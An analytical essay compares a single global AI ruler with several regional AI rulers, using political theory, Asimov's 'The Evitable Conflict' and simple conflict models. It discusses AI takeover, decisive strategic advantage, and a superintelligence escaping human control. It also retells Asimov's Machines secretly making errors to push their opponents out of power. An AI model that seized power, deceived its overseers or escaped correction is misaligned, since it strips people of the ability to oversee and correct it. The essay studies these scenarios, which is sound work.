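# One global AI ruler or many regional ones: which would face less conflict?

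## What the question asks

If AI systems ever came to govern, one might rule the whole world, or several might each rule a region. The question is which arrangement would face less conflict. People have long asked a similar question about human rulers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces that debate from Dante, who in the early fourteenth century wanted one monarch above all kings to judge their quarrels, to Kant, who feared that a universal monarchy would become despotic and then collapse.

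Asimov (1950) applied the question to AI in "The Evitable Conflict", a story in *I, Robot* that combines elements of both arrangements. In 2052, four Regions divide the Earth, with capitals in Shanghai, Geneva, Ottawa and a new city in Nigeria. Each has a Machine, a computer too complex for any human to check, which plans the Region's production and labour. A human Vice-Co-ordinator serves alongside each Machine, though the Eastern one admits that his job is largely a sinecure. A World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, presides over all four Regions from New York.

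Small things have begun to go wrong: a steel company has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain has produced too little. Byerley suspects that somebody is disobeying the Machines to discredit them. If people abandoned the Machines, he says, "it will be the law of the jungle again", and he can find a motive in every Region: the East has half of humanity, the Tropics have more than half of the resources, Europeans remember ruling the world, and the North is the strongest but is losing its lead. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, thinks the Machines are making the errors deliberately. They obey a law against harming human beings, which for them has widened into a law against harming humanity, and she believes nothing would harm humanity more than losing the Machines. Each error is just large enough that one of their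 opponents loses a factory or a post, and nobody fights. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

Asimov favored central government. In *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, Reger finds in the early fiction a belief that political unification is good and perhaps inevitable, and quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov preferred government by a "distant bureaucrat" to government by "the neighborhood bully". The story is also peaceful because Asimov gives all four Machines the same built-in goal, the good of humanity. Europe's Machine advises Europe to live as an economic appendage of the North, which a ruler focused on its own region's standing would be unlikely to do. Since the Machines share a goal, they could arguably be counted as one ruler rather than four.

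### What makes a ruler one

A global AI is a single AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, with final authority over all regions. A regional AI authority is an AI system with final authority over one part of the world and no authority above it. "One AI" could mean one model (the trained system itself), one controller or one chain of command, and the number of each can easily differ. For example, a company could sell the same model to two hostile governments, which would be two separate authorities if each gave it its own instructions, secrets and weapons. A single authority could also run on dozens of different models.

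Regional systems may not share a common policy even if they are all copies of one model. Copies that each aim at the good of humanity should agree on where to send a scarce shipment of grain, at least if they have the same information. But if each copy's aim is the good of "my region", they will disagree over the grain, because those words refer to a different region for each copy.

The political scientist Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that organised violence is under one power when those who control it cannot decide independently of each other and always operate as a "team". By this test, there are several AI rulers if the system in one region could decide on its own to use force, even if all the systems share the same code. Otherwise there is one ruler, though it may be quite spread out. Wendt thinks that a world state could leave culture, economy and local politics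 to its parts, subcontract enforcement to national armies and do without a single person at the top.

It also matters whether people still stand behind the rulers. An AI might govern a region on behalf of a party, a government or an electorate that can redirect it or switch it off. Its wars are then their wars, and much of what scholars know about states should apply, with the complication that the people nominally in charge may not understand what their system is doing. Or nobody can overrule it, and its aims are whatever its makers and its training left it with. Asimov's world looks like the former and works like the latter. When Byerley proposes to outlaw the Machines' opponents, Calvin predicts that he will find himself hampered at every turn. (She also believes that Byerley is a robot.)

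Not every theory of war between states applies to AI rulers. Kant expected republics to go to war less readily than states whose subjects have no say, but that argument does not apply if the ruler answers to no citizens. Wendt's theory depends on individuals and groups struggling for recognition, which an AI may not need. Kenneth Waltz's theory, as Wendt summarises it, assumes less about the rulers. Where no authority stands above the states, those that fail to balance, meaning to arm or ally against the strongest, disappear over time, whether or not anyone intends or understands the process. That reasoning could apply to any ruler that can be defeated.

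### Anarchy, hierarchy and the singleton

In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "English school" of scholars holds that states without a common ruler can still form a society with norms and enforceable rules. The opposite of anarchy is hierarchy, in which one authority can command the others. Regional AI authorities would be in anarchy with each other, while a global AI would be at the top of a hierarchy.

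Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with several multipolar. *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro's study of the decades after the Cold War, explains why a unipolar world does not have a ruler. The sole great power's superiority is incomplete, other states keep considerable freedom of action, and the system remains anarchic. Writers on AI use these terms more loosely. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. That definition would cover a world in which one AI is far ahead of the rest but leaves them their independence, which Monteiro would call unipolar.

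A hegemon is the strongest power in a system, which leads the others but does not necessarily rule them. (Monteiro keeps the word for a power strong enough to control the external behaviour of all other states, and he says his theory stops applying at that point because the system has become hierarchical.) A world government replaces the other powers as final authorities, so the record of leading states can show only a limited amount about a global AI ruler. By Monteiro's count, the United States spent thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War at war, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those wars don't show that a global ruler would face as much conflict, because the governments on the other side had forces of their own and no superior, a condition that a world government would have removed. William Wohlforth, whom Monteiro is answering, argued that American preponderance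 discourages other major powers from competing. Even if he is right, the subjects of a global ruler might not show the same restraint.

In writing about AI, the nearest term for a global ruler is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A singleton need not be uniform inside or have a headquarters. If all advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count them, together with those values, as one agency.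 Asimov's four Machines, which share a law and have no visible chain of command, arguably qualify as a singleton.

These definitions can settle part of the question before any argument is made. A singleton can by definition suppress every internal threat, so no revolt can topple one. A global AI is defined only by its final authority and might lack that power, so whether a revolt could topple it remains open. Wendt's world state holds a monopoly on the *legitimate* use of organised violence, which means its subjects must regard its rule as right. He excludes armed gangs and despotic empires that hold on by force alone. A global AI that kept the peace through fear could therefore be a singleton without being a world state, and an argument that a world state would be peaceful would not apply to it.

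### What counts as conflict

War between rulers is the obvious kind of conflict, but it needs at least two rulers, so it logically cannot happen under a single global AI. This rules out less conflict than it seems to. Monteiro sorts wars into six kinds by the rank of the parties. He accepts that a world with one great power cannot have a war between great powers, but argues that the great power can still fight weaker states, and that weaker states can still fight each other.

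Revolt is conflict between a ruler and those beneath it. Under a global AI, the rebels might be people or a regional part of the system that has broken from the chain of command, and a large enough revolt is a civil war. Historians would call a battle between two provinces a war if each had its own AI ruler, but a revolt or civil war if both belonged to one global AI, even if the same number of people died. A comparison that counted only wars between rulers would therefore favour the global AI, because it would count the battle only in the regional case.

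Coercion without fighting is harder to classify. In Asimov's story, the owner of an iodine plant loses it to a more efficient competitor because the Machine failed to warn him, and an engineer quits his post after the Machine's second answer contradicts, he says, its first. Neither is physically harmed, and neither learns why this happened. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces only a few background conditions, so its inhabitants would hardly notice it from day to day. Such an order would score zero on a measure of deaths, and so would a tyranny too complete for anyone to resist, Kant's "graveyard of freedom". It seems better to record coercion separately than to count it as violence, so that people can agree on what each arrangement would do even if they disagree about which they would rather live under.

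The conflict attributed to an order also includes the struggle to set it up, such as wars of conquest, coups, and sabotage of a rival's project before it can succeed. Counting only the conflict that occurs after one side has won would leave these out.

### Three questions in one

The comparison thus involves three questions. Is one ruler more peaceful once it is in place? Do several rulers tend to become one? How much harm does the transition cause? Rousseau's response to an earlier peace plan shows how far the answers can differ. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent federation of European princes, with a congress to judge their disputes and a joint war against any member that defied it. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, and said that if it existed for a single day it would last for ever. But he did not believe the princes would agree to it. He thought only a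 revolution could bring it about, and wrote that this might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

Disputes about AI rulers divide the same way, into those about life after unification and those about whether unification happens at all. The first group includes the dispute over whether one ruler would end war or only move the fighting inside its borders. The second includes the dispute over whether regional AIs would fight until one is left, or would last because nothing makes a central system stronger or cheaper.

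Wendt takes the boldest position on that second matter, calling a world state inevitable and guessing that it will arrive within a hundred years. He cites as evidence Robert Carneiro's estimate that the Earth had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 states when Wendt wrote. Wendt grants that counting "states" three thousand years ago is difficult and that decolonisation pushed the number up again in the twentieth century. The long decline also doesn't prove that the number will fall to one. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little apart from death lies beyond the power of human free will and social construction. Bostrom, writing in the same year, thought only that an eventual singleton was more likely than not.

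The cost of the passage depends on the route. Bostrom expects particular danger where one nation or group tries to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power, and he adds that trying to prevent one can be costly too. Some simple arithmetic shows how this cost bears on the rest. Let *K* be the harm done in getting from several rulers to one, *S* the yearly harm from conflict under several, *G* the yearly harm under a single global ruler, and *T* the number of years for which the single order lasts. Unification then reduces the total only if

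*K* < *T* × (*S* − *G*).

Rousseau worried that *K* might exceed the right-hand side even if *T* were ages long. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might keep a singleton stable for ever, so AI could make *T* longer than Rousseau had in mind. A slight yearly advantage would then eventually outweigh even a terrible transition, and a slight yearly disadvantage would keep accumulating with no way out. The comparison fails if the transition could kill everyone, because no years would remain in which to make up for the harm. It also changes if several rulers would eventually become one anyway. *K* is then unavoidable, but people can still influence when and how the transition happens and which system ends up in charge.

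## The case that one global AI would mean less conflict

The argument that a single ruler brings peace depends on how people behave when nobody can stop them from attacking each other, not on the ruler being wise or kind. Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan*, published in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars.

### From equality to war

Hobbes begins with the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. This equality makes people about equally hopeful of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. A farmer with a good field has to expect others to come in force and take it, and whoever takes it will then face the same danger from others.

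Fear then gives even peaceful people a reason to attack. Hobbes calls this fear "diffidence", meaning distrust, and thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as possible until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Even people who would be content with a modest holding have to do this, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would eventually defeat anyone who only defended themselves. Hobbes names two other causes of quarrel: competition for gain, and glory, which makes people fight over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

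In *Leviathan*, Hobbes counts the time between battles as part of war, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. He argues that promises cannot end war, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". Giving up force is reasonable if everyone does it together, but anyone who does so alone is open to attack. Hobbes's solution is a "common power" strong enough to keep everyone in awe. If it is too weak to protect people, they will go back to relying on their own strength.

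Hobbes does not extend this argument to a world ruler. He describes kings as facing each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, but he thinks this protects their subjects' industry and so causes much less misery than a war between individuals. The case for a global AI therefore depends on regional AI authorities being more dangerous to each other than seventeenth-century kings were. That seems plausible, since frontier forts do not protect the workshops behind them from a nuclear missile, an engineered disease or an attack on the power grid.

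Not all of Hobbes's causes of conflict apply to AI. Glory may not, since an AI need not care about insults, although its makers could make it care about its region's honour. Rough equality may also be absent if one system is so far ahead that it has nothing to fear from the rest. Competition and diffidence rest on weaker assumptions. An AI ruler would have grounds for both if it had a goal that required resources and that its own destruction would frustrate, and if it could not be sure of its neighbour's intentions.

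### Arming for defence

The modern form of Hobbes's argument is the security dilemma. A state arms to protect itself, but its neighbour cannot tell this from preparation for an attack, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Suppose one regional AI installs missile interceptors. They cannot hurt anybody, but they would weaken the other region's retaliation and so make a first strike safer for the region that owns them. The neighbour responds by building more missiles. Software could make defence and attack even harder to tell apart. A regional AI that searches its own networks for weaknesses to repair will also find the weaknesses of every neighbour that runs the same programs.

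This can happen even if both rulers would rather have peace. Suppose each gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it arms while its neighbour holds back, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while its neighbour arms. Let *p* be the probability that the neighbour arms. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and arming is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so holding back is better only if

*p* < 1/3.

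Both rulers like mutual restraint best, yet each will arm once it puts the chance of the other arming above one in three. Now add a common power that takes more than 2 points from whoever arms. Holding back becomes the better choice whatever the neighbour does, and neither ruler has to guess at the other's intentions. (The numbers are invented, and a ruler that badly wanted its neighbour's land would need a larger penalty.)

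Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, follows Waltz in attributing most wars to a process in which statesmen under anarchy react to each other's moves until they deliberately provoke a war or lose control of events. The underlying cause is distrust among states that can rely only on themselves. Regional AIs would be in the same position, and if they reacted faster than human governments, there might be less time to catch a mistake.

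### What one agency could prevent

Bostrom gives a broader reason for wanting a singleton, arguing that any singleton could solve global coordination problems. These are problems in which independent agencies cannot reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. His first example is an arms race with weapons that could cause extinction, including future weapons based on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He notes that arms races are costly even when no war follows. He also fears a race to colonise space, which, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, would "burn up our cosmic commons".

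Bostrom's other two examples have less to do with fighting. One is extreme inequality, where a single state, elite or person gets a decisive technology first and uses it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of resources. The winner might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom argues that one created beforehand could divide the benefits more fairly. The other is evolution in a bad direction, where competition rewards traits that lead to a terrible future and only a singleton could change which traits are rewarded. Someone could accept both as reasons for a single ruler and still doubt that it would face less conflict.

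Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, extend the worry to a world developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such AI might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build, and stopping everyone from building one could take extreme surveillance and restraint. They also expect developers racing each other to skimp on safety. Their remedies include gradually improving existing global governance and favouring paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. That actor could use its lead to stabilise the world if it had to.

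The doomsday device is a serious problem for regional rulers, because a region that watched its own laboratories closely could still be destroyed by a neighbour's carelessness. A global AI would face the problem too, because if a small group could build the device in a basement, the quality of surveillance would matter more than the number of rulers.

Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and one that is able to solve coordination problems might not want to. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, it may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks, and Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket". He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

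### Order kept by a leading power

Some scholars of international relations also argue that concentrated power produces order. Hegemonic stability theory holds that the world economy is healthiest when a single country dominates it. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, credits the idea mainly to the economist Charles Kindleberger. Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. In his view, a stabiliser had to keep a market open to other countries' goods, go on lending when times were bad and provide emergency finance in a crisis.

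Kindleberger treated stability as a public good, meaning that no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work of maintaining it to others, and too little gets done unless a dominant power does more than its share. Gilpin also gave a dominant power this role, but he thought it acted out of self-interest. In his version, powerful states build an economic order that suits themselves, and others may benefit too. Such a power might threaten to cut off trade or investment to make weaker countries contribute.

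Gilpin's theory of war, which he traces to Thucydides, has a similar structure. A system of states is stable while it has a clear hierarchy and no state challenges the leader, but it becomes unstable when a lower-ranking state grows faster than the leader. Sparta led Greece while power depended on farming and land armies, but trade and navies came to matter more, and Athens was better at both. Eventually the Spartans assumed they would have to fight Athens and were only deciding when.

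A global AI could tax every region to pay for order, so no region could leave the cost to others, and the AI would not need to be generous like Kindleberger's leader. It would be more like Gilpin's self-interested leader, since an AI with almost any aim would have reason to stop its regions from destroying resources it could use. It might also escape the decline that Gilpin expects of hegemons. Sparta could not stop Athens from building ships, but Bostrom thinks an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter most to its security.

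The theory's record is too weak to support the case by itself. According to Cohen, American scholars debated it for about two decades before it faded, and the decline of American power that had prompted it was exaggerated. Robert Keohane, who named the theory in 1980, did not agree with it. Most of the debate was about trade and finance rather than war. Gilpin admits that his theory of war cannot predict when a great war will come, who will start it or what will follow.

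Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argues that the United States' lead was too wide for other states to combine against it, as most scholars then expected they soon would. In the passages that Monteiro quotes, he argues that no major power will adopt a policy that depends on defeating the United States, so the rivalry for leadership that troubled earlier systems disappears. He argues that lesser rivalries also weaken, because there is little doubt who will win once the leader takes sides, and weaker states find it easier to join the leader than to arm against it.

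Monteiro, who also considers wars against weak states, objects that the leader might withdraw. In his reply, Wohlforth (2012) granted that the power gap alone does not explain the low level of conflict among major powers, and that the leader must also choose to provide security in the most important regions. He still held that the years since 1990 had been unusually peaceful.

Wohlforth's reasoning doesn't depend on human psychology, but it does require rulers to see who would win. Scholars can disagree about that even for countries whose ships and factories they can count. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that the United States was still safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else, while a reply on the Cato Institute's website called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Regional AIs might well misjudge rivals whose strength lay in secret software, which would be harder to measure.

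A global AI with a monopoly of force would have no rivals, so conflict could not start from rivals misjudging each other. It would also be less free to withdraw from a region. An American president can bring troops home from another continent and still govern the United States, but a global AI that stopped keeping the peace in a region would in effect stop ruling it.

### What an AI ruler could add

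The argument so far applies equally to a human world government. An AI might do the job better, partly because it could watch more. Bostrom lists improved surveillance, including reliable lie detection, among the technologies that could help a singleton to form. An AI could compare satellite images, shipping records and electricity use from every region at once, which human inspectors could not do. Surveillance matters because a penalty deters only if the offender expects to be caught. In the example of the two rulers, a penalty of just over 2 points was enough when detection was certain. If the common power caught only half of all offenders, the penalty would have to be just over 4 points. But Bostrom also notes that wider use of cryptography could make strong central control harder.

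Enforcement might also be more even. A human governor may take bribes or spare his friends, and a province whose neighbour escapes punishment has a reason to rearm. Copies of one AI could apply the same rule everywhere, which comes close to Hobbes's condition that people lay down their arms when others do too. But the copies would also make the same mistakes everywhere, such as misidentifying a harmless kind of factory as a weapons plant.

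Human rulers also die, and wars have often followed when nobody agreed on the heir. An AI does not age, and its operators could restore it from a copy after an accident. It would still need changes, and choosing its next version would amount to choosing a new ruler. If people controlled the AI, their deaths, elections and coups would matter as much as they do now. No government has yet worked this way, so all these advantages are predictions.

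### From the first AGI project to a world government

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes in *AGI and World Government* (2026) how such a ruler could come about without anyone setting out to create it. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, and assumes that developers can make it do what they intend. The first project to build AGI must then decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board controls that too.

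Unless others act fast, the project then has a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Whether to hand power back would be its own choice. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. The outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how much the project depends on outsiders. Forethought also lists other possibilities, including one in which competitors soon catch up and not much happens.

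Whether a project ends up ruling also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to, because its government has far more force and can take it over. No higher authority can take over a government's project, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make computer chips, until they got access to the AI. An international consortium would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries outside to oppose it.

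Forethought recommends ways to make such a government less dangerous. It would rather have governments lead the first project than a company, because corporate boards were not designed or tested for political power. It wants several governments in charge, and prefers a coalition of democracies to a global vote, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept a global vote. Votes would be weighted so that small countries did not get far more power per person than large ones, and fixed so that no country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation.

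Of the six recommendations, the most relevant to conflict is that countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would not violate their sovereignty. Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to tempt outsiders to steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes. Trying to create a global AI ruler could therefore start a war, even if that ruler might later keep the peace.

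Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim they are right all things considered. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum copy of the same note, add that government control might concentrate power more than private control would. They use a simple model to argue for joint control. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and all *n* leaders must agree to do it, the chance of autocracy is 0.2^*n*, or 0.16% with four countries. The calculation assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, but one crisis could push allied governments in the same direction. A reader posting as Ebenezer Dukakis commented that national elections might become contests for control of the global project, which would leave "a single global polity with a single point of failure".

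### Does the enforcer have to be one AI?

Even if all of this is right, Hobbes's argument calls for a common power, which need not be a single AI. Regional AIs might instead sign a treaty that limits their weapons and set up a joint force to punish violations. Bostrom does not mention treaties, but he counts a moral code that enforces itself as a possible singleton, along with a world republic. Agents would favour others that followed the code, so once enough had joined and could check on each other, the rest would have an interest in joining too. A treaty could work similarly if it came with the powers of a singleton. A ban on one weapon would not have those powers, although it might still prevent a war. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn likewise say that a monitoring regime could stabilise the world if it caught dangerous projects in time.

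Supporters of a single AI can answer with Kindleberger's point about public goods. Every member of a treaty gains when somebody punishes a violator, but each would rather leave the punishing to another, especially when the violator is the strongest member. A joint force with its own weapons and budget would avoid this problem. But it would have to be strong enough to defeat any group of members that turned against it, or the members would rely on their own arms again. If the regional AIs kept a veto over the force, the strongest could block any action against itself. Without a veto, they would have a ruler above them, though it need not be an AI.

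## The case that regional AIs would fight until one is left

Regional AI authorities could end up with a single ruler even if they never agree to put a common power above themselves. Rulers who fear each other keep trying to get stronger, and each conquest leaves one ruler fewer. This outcome requires that the rulers want to dominate each other, that one of them is able to dominate the rest, and that no new rivals appear afterwards.

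### Why rulers who want safety might seek domination

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that even states that only want to be safe have reason to seek domination. He summarises this theory, offensive realism, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the closing chapter of the 2014 edition of his book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. He begins with five assumptions. States live in anarchy. Each has some ability to attack the others. None can be certain what the others intend. Each values survival above its other goals, since it must survive to pursue them. States are rational, meaning they are reasonably good at choosing strategies that keep them alive.

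None of these assumptions makes any state aggressive. Hobbes's argument relied on some people enjoying conquest, but Mearsheimer's needs only a small chance that a neighbour is hostile. A threatened state has nobody to call for help (he calls this the "9-1-1" problem), so it has to rely on its own strength. The stronger it is compared with its neighbours, the less likely they are to attack, so it looks for chances to gain power and to stop others from gaining any. It is safest when no other great power is left. Mearsheimer calls such a state a hegemon, meaning it dominates its system rather than merely leading it.

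In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) gives an example of how quickly intentions can change. In 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan and with the Soviet Union against Germany, but within a few years both alliances had reversed. He adds that the chance of violence does not have to be high for people to worry about it constantly, because the consequences are so terrible.

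Regional AI authorities would by definition be in anarchy, and an AI that governed a region could presumably attack its neighbours. It is less clear that they would be uncertain about each other's intentions, because one AI might be able to inspect another's code, whereas no president can inspect a rival's mind. But Mearsheimer is especially worried about future intentions, since nobody knows who will lead a country in five years. A software update could change a regional AI as much as a new leader could change a country, so inspecting the current version would not reveal the next version's goals.

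Mearsheimer thinks capabilities are fairly easy to measure because they consist mostly of objects that others can see and count. AI is harder to count, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that two rivals could therefore go to war with each expecting to win. One rival might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

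The assumption about survival is the weakest. An AI that cares only about some outcome in the world might accept destruction if the winner would bring about the same outcome. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website about how AI systems might gain power, assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one. If so, only regional AIs with different goals would have as much reason to fight for survival as the states in Mearsheimer's theory.

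Trying to become a hegemon may not make a ruler safer, even if being one would. By Mearsheimer's own count, only the United States has come to dominate its region in modern times. Napoleonic France, Germany under the Kaiser and again under Hitler, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all tried and failed. A ruler that put survival first might decide from this record not to try. *The Best Defense*, in The National Interest, explains that "defensive realists" also start from anarchy and fear but expect states to stop well short of hegemony where geography, technology or social organisation favours defence.

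Some writers on AI races prefer this milder theory. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models states as defensive realists that act mainly to prevent threats to their survival, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes them as competing to preserve their relative power rather than to dominate. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers a little evidence for the harsher theory. It reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that tended towards restraint, won none of its simulated nuclear crises when they had no deadline. When there was a deadline, the model became far more willing to escalate and won 75% of them.

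In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), Tinnirello applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI. He discusses Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. On Mearsheimer's assumptions, states would struggle to keep to it, since each would fear what a rival might do if it got the technology first. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the idea that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the top of that hierarchy.

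### Whether oceans would still protect anyone

Mearsheimer does not expect the struggle to leave a single winner. He thinks global hegemony is impossible, because sending and supplying armies across the Atlantic or Pacific is too difficult and nationalism makes a hostile country very hard to occupy and rule. In his view, a state can at most dominate its own region. The *Virginia Quarterly Review* quotes his conclusion that "the world is condemned to perpetual great-power competition".

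A regional AI authority would already dominate its own region. Mearsheimer advises states in that position to keep other regions divided, because great powers that have to worry about each other cannot interfere in distant places. A regional AI that followed this advice might arm a rebel province on another continent, which would cause plenty of conflict but increase the number of rulers. Offensive realism therefore supports the idea that regional AIs would keep fighting more than the idea that one would win.

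That could change if AI weakened the two obstacles. The political scientist Christopher Layne has already questioned the first, arguing that the Atlantic did not stop the United States from dominating Western Europe after 1945. An attack on a power grid or an army's communications also needs no ships. Holding the territory would still require machines on the ground, with fuel and spare parts. But a conqueror that captured working robot factories could send less across the sea.

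Nationalism matters partly because an occupier needs people to work. *Paths to singleton* gives a similar reason why strong agents today usually trade with weaker ones instead of robbing them. Conquest is expensive, and the weaker side's most valuable asset is often its people, but enslaving them would destroy most of that value. An AI, however, might fill captured computers with copies of itself and use the computers as productively as their previous owner did.

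A simple inequality shows why this matters. Let *V* be the value of everything in a neighbour's region, *u* the share of it that a conqueror could use, *p* the chance of winning, *C* the cost of the war and *F* the value of the trade that the attacker would give up. Attacking pays if

*p* × *u* × *V* > *C* + *F*.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *p* is 0.8, *C* is 30 and *F* is 20. If the conqueror could use only 30% of what it took, it would gain 24 on average and pay 50, so it would do better to trade. If it could use 90%, it would gain 72, and war would pay. (The numbers are invented, and an attacker that feared for its survival might not care whether war was profitable.)

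*Paths to singleton* suggests that a defending AI could reduce *u* by designing its software or hardware to become useless if captured. Other rulers could raise *C* by punishing the attacker. But the essay also describes a situation that would make war more likely, in which the first AI to retool for conflict gains a large advantage, even though the whole group would be better off trading. A weaker AI that specialised in fighting might defeat a stronger one that had neglected its defences.

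Nuclear weapons could protect a region even if oceans no longer did, since a ruler facing defeat could still destroy much of what the attacker wanted. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If he is right, an AI could be much stronger than its neighbours and still be unable to conquer them.

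### How a lead becomes decisive

Conquest would be easier for a ruler with a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether anyone gains such an advantage depends largely on the speed of the transition to superintelligence. If the transition takes days, the leading project will probably finish before a second has properly started, whereas a transition lasting decades would give competitors time to catch up.

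Suppose that the capability of every AI doubles every *d* months, and that one region is *h* months ahead of its nearest rival. Its AI is then more capable by a factor of

2^(*h*/*d*).

A six-month lead makes the leader only 19% more capable if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Nobody knows how large the gap would have to be for the leader to conquer the others. If it had to be a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, a six-month lead would be enough only if capability doubled about every 27 days or faster.

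In this calculation the ratio between the two AIs' capabilities stays the same, because both grow at the same rate. The ratio widens only if the more capable AI grows at a faster rate. Suppose an AI that is twice as capable takes half as long to double its capability, and that one region starts 10% ahead. When its rival's capability has doubled, the leader is 22% ahead. When the rival's capability has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable as its rival. But if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find, the gap would shrink.

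Fighting can magnify an advantage. In Lanchester's law, a model of combat, an army with twice as many soldiers can have four times the fighting strength. Conquest also makes the winner larger, so if one of four equal regions absorbs another, it becomes twice the size of each remaining rival. Those two could still match it by forming an alliance, so whether the first conquest leads to more depends on whether they trust each other enough to do that.

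Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But the United States did not conquer the world during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons, before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to attack. Regional AIs might choose to attack, but they too would need time to turn better software into enough factories, weapons and robots.

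A ruler with a decisive advantage might not have to conquer anyone immediately. Carayannis and Draper (2023), drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, describe how the first country to develop AGI might make its economic or military supremacy permanent by keeping rivals from developing AGI. This would be harder among regional AI authorities, because every region would already have an advanced AI. The leader would have to stop its rivals from improving their AIs, or disable those AIs.

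Rivals may also keep up. *Paths to singleton* lists three ways this could happen: the leader might rent out its AI because that is the most profitable way to use it, its methods might leak, or further improvements might become too expensive to be worth making. In *The Great AI Game*, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open-source models have consistently come close to the best models within months. Mark Leonard, a contributor to the 2026 collection *Geopolitics of AI*, predicts that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage", as quoted in a note on the collection by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

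But a gap of a few months protects the followers only while progress is slow. An AI three months behind would be about 84% as capable as the leader if capability doubled every year, but only an eighth as capable if it doubled every month. Leaks are also less likely if the rulers stop trading and guard their software as military secrets. Current open models exist because companies publish them, and regional AIs at risk of war might publish nothing.

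### The second transition

Even if no AI gains a decisive advantage at first, one might do so later, in what Bostrom calls a second transition. The first transition might produce several powers of similar strength, for example because they all run simulated human brains or early forms of machine intelligence. Someone might then find a much better design, and progress could suddenly speed up again. The leader in that later race might become a singleton.

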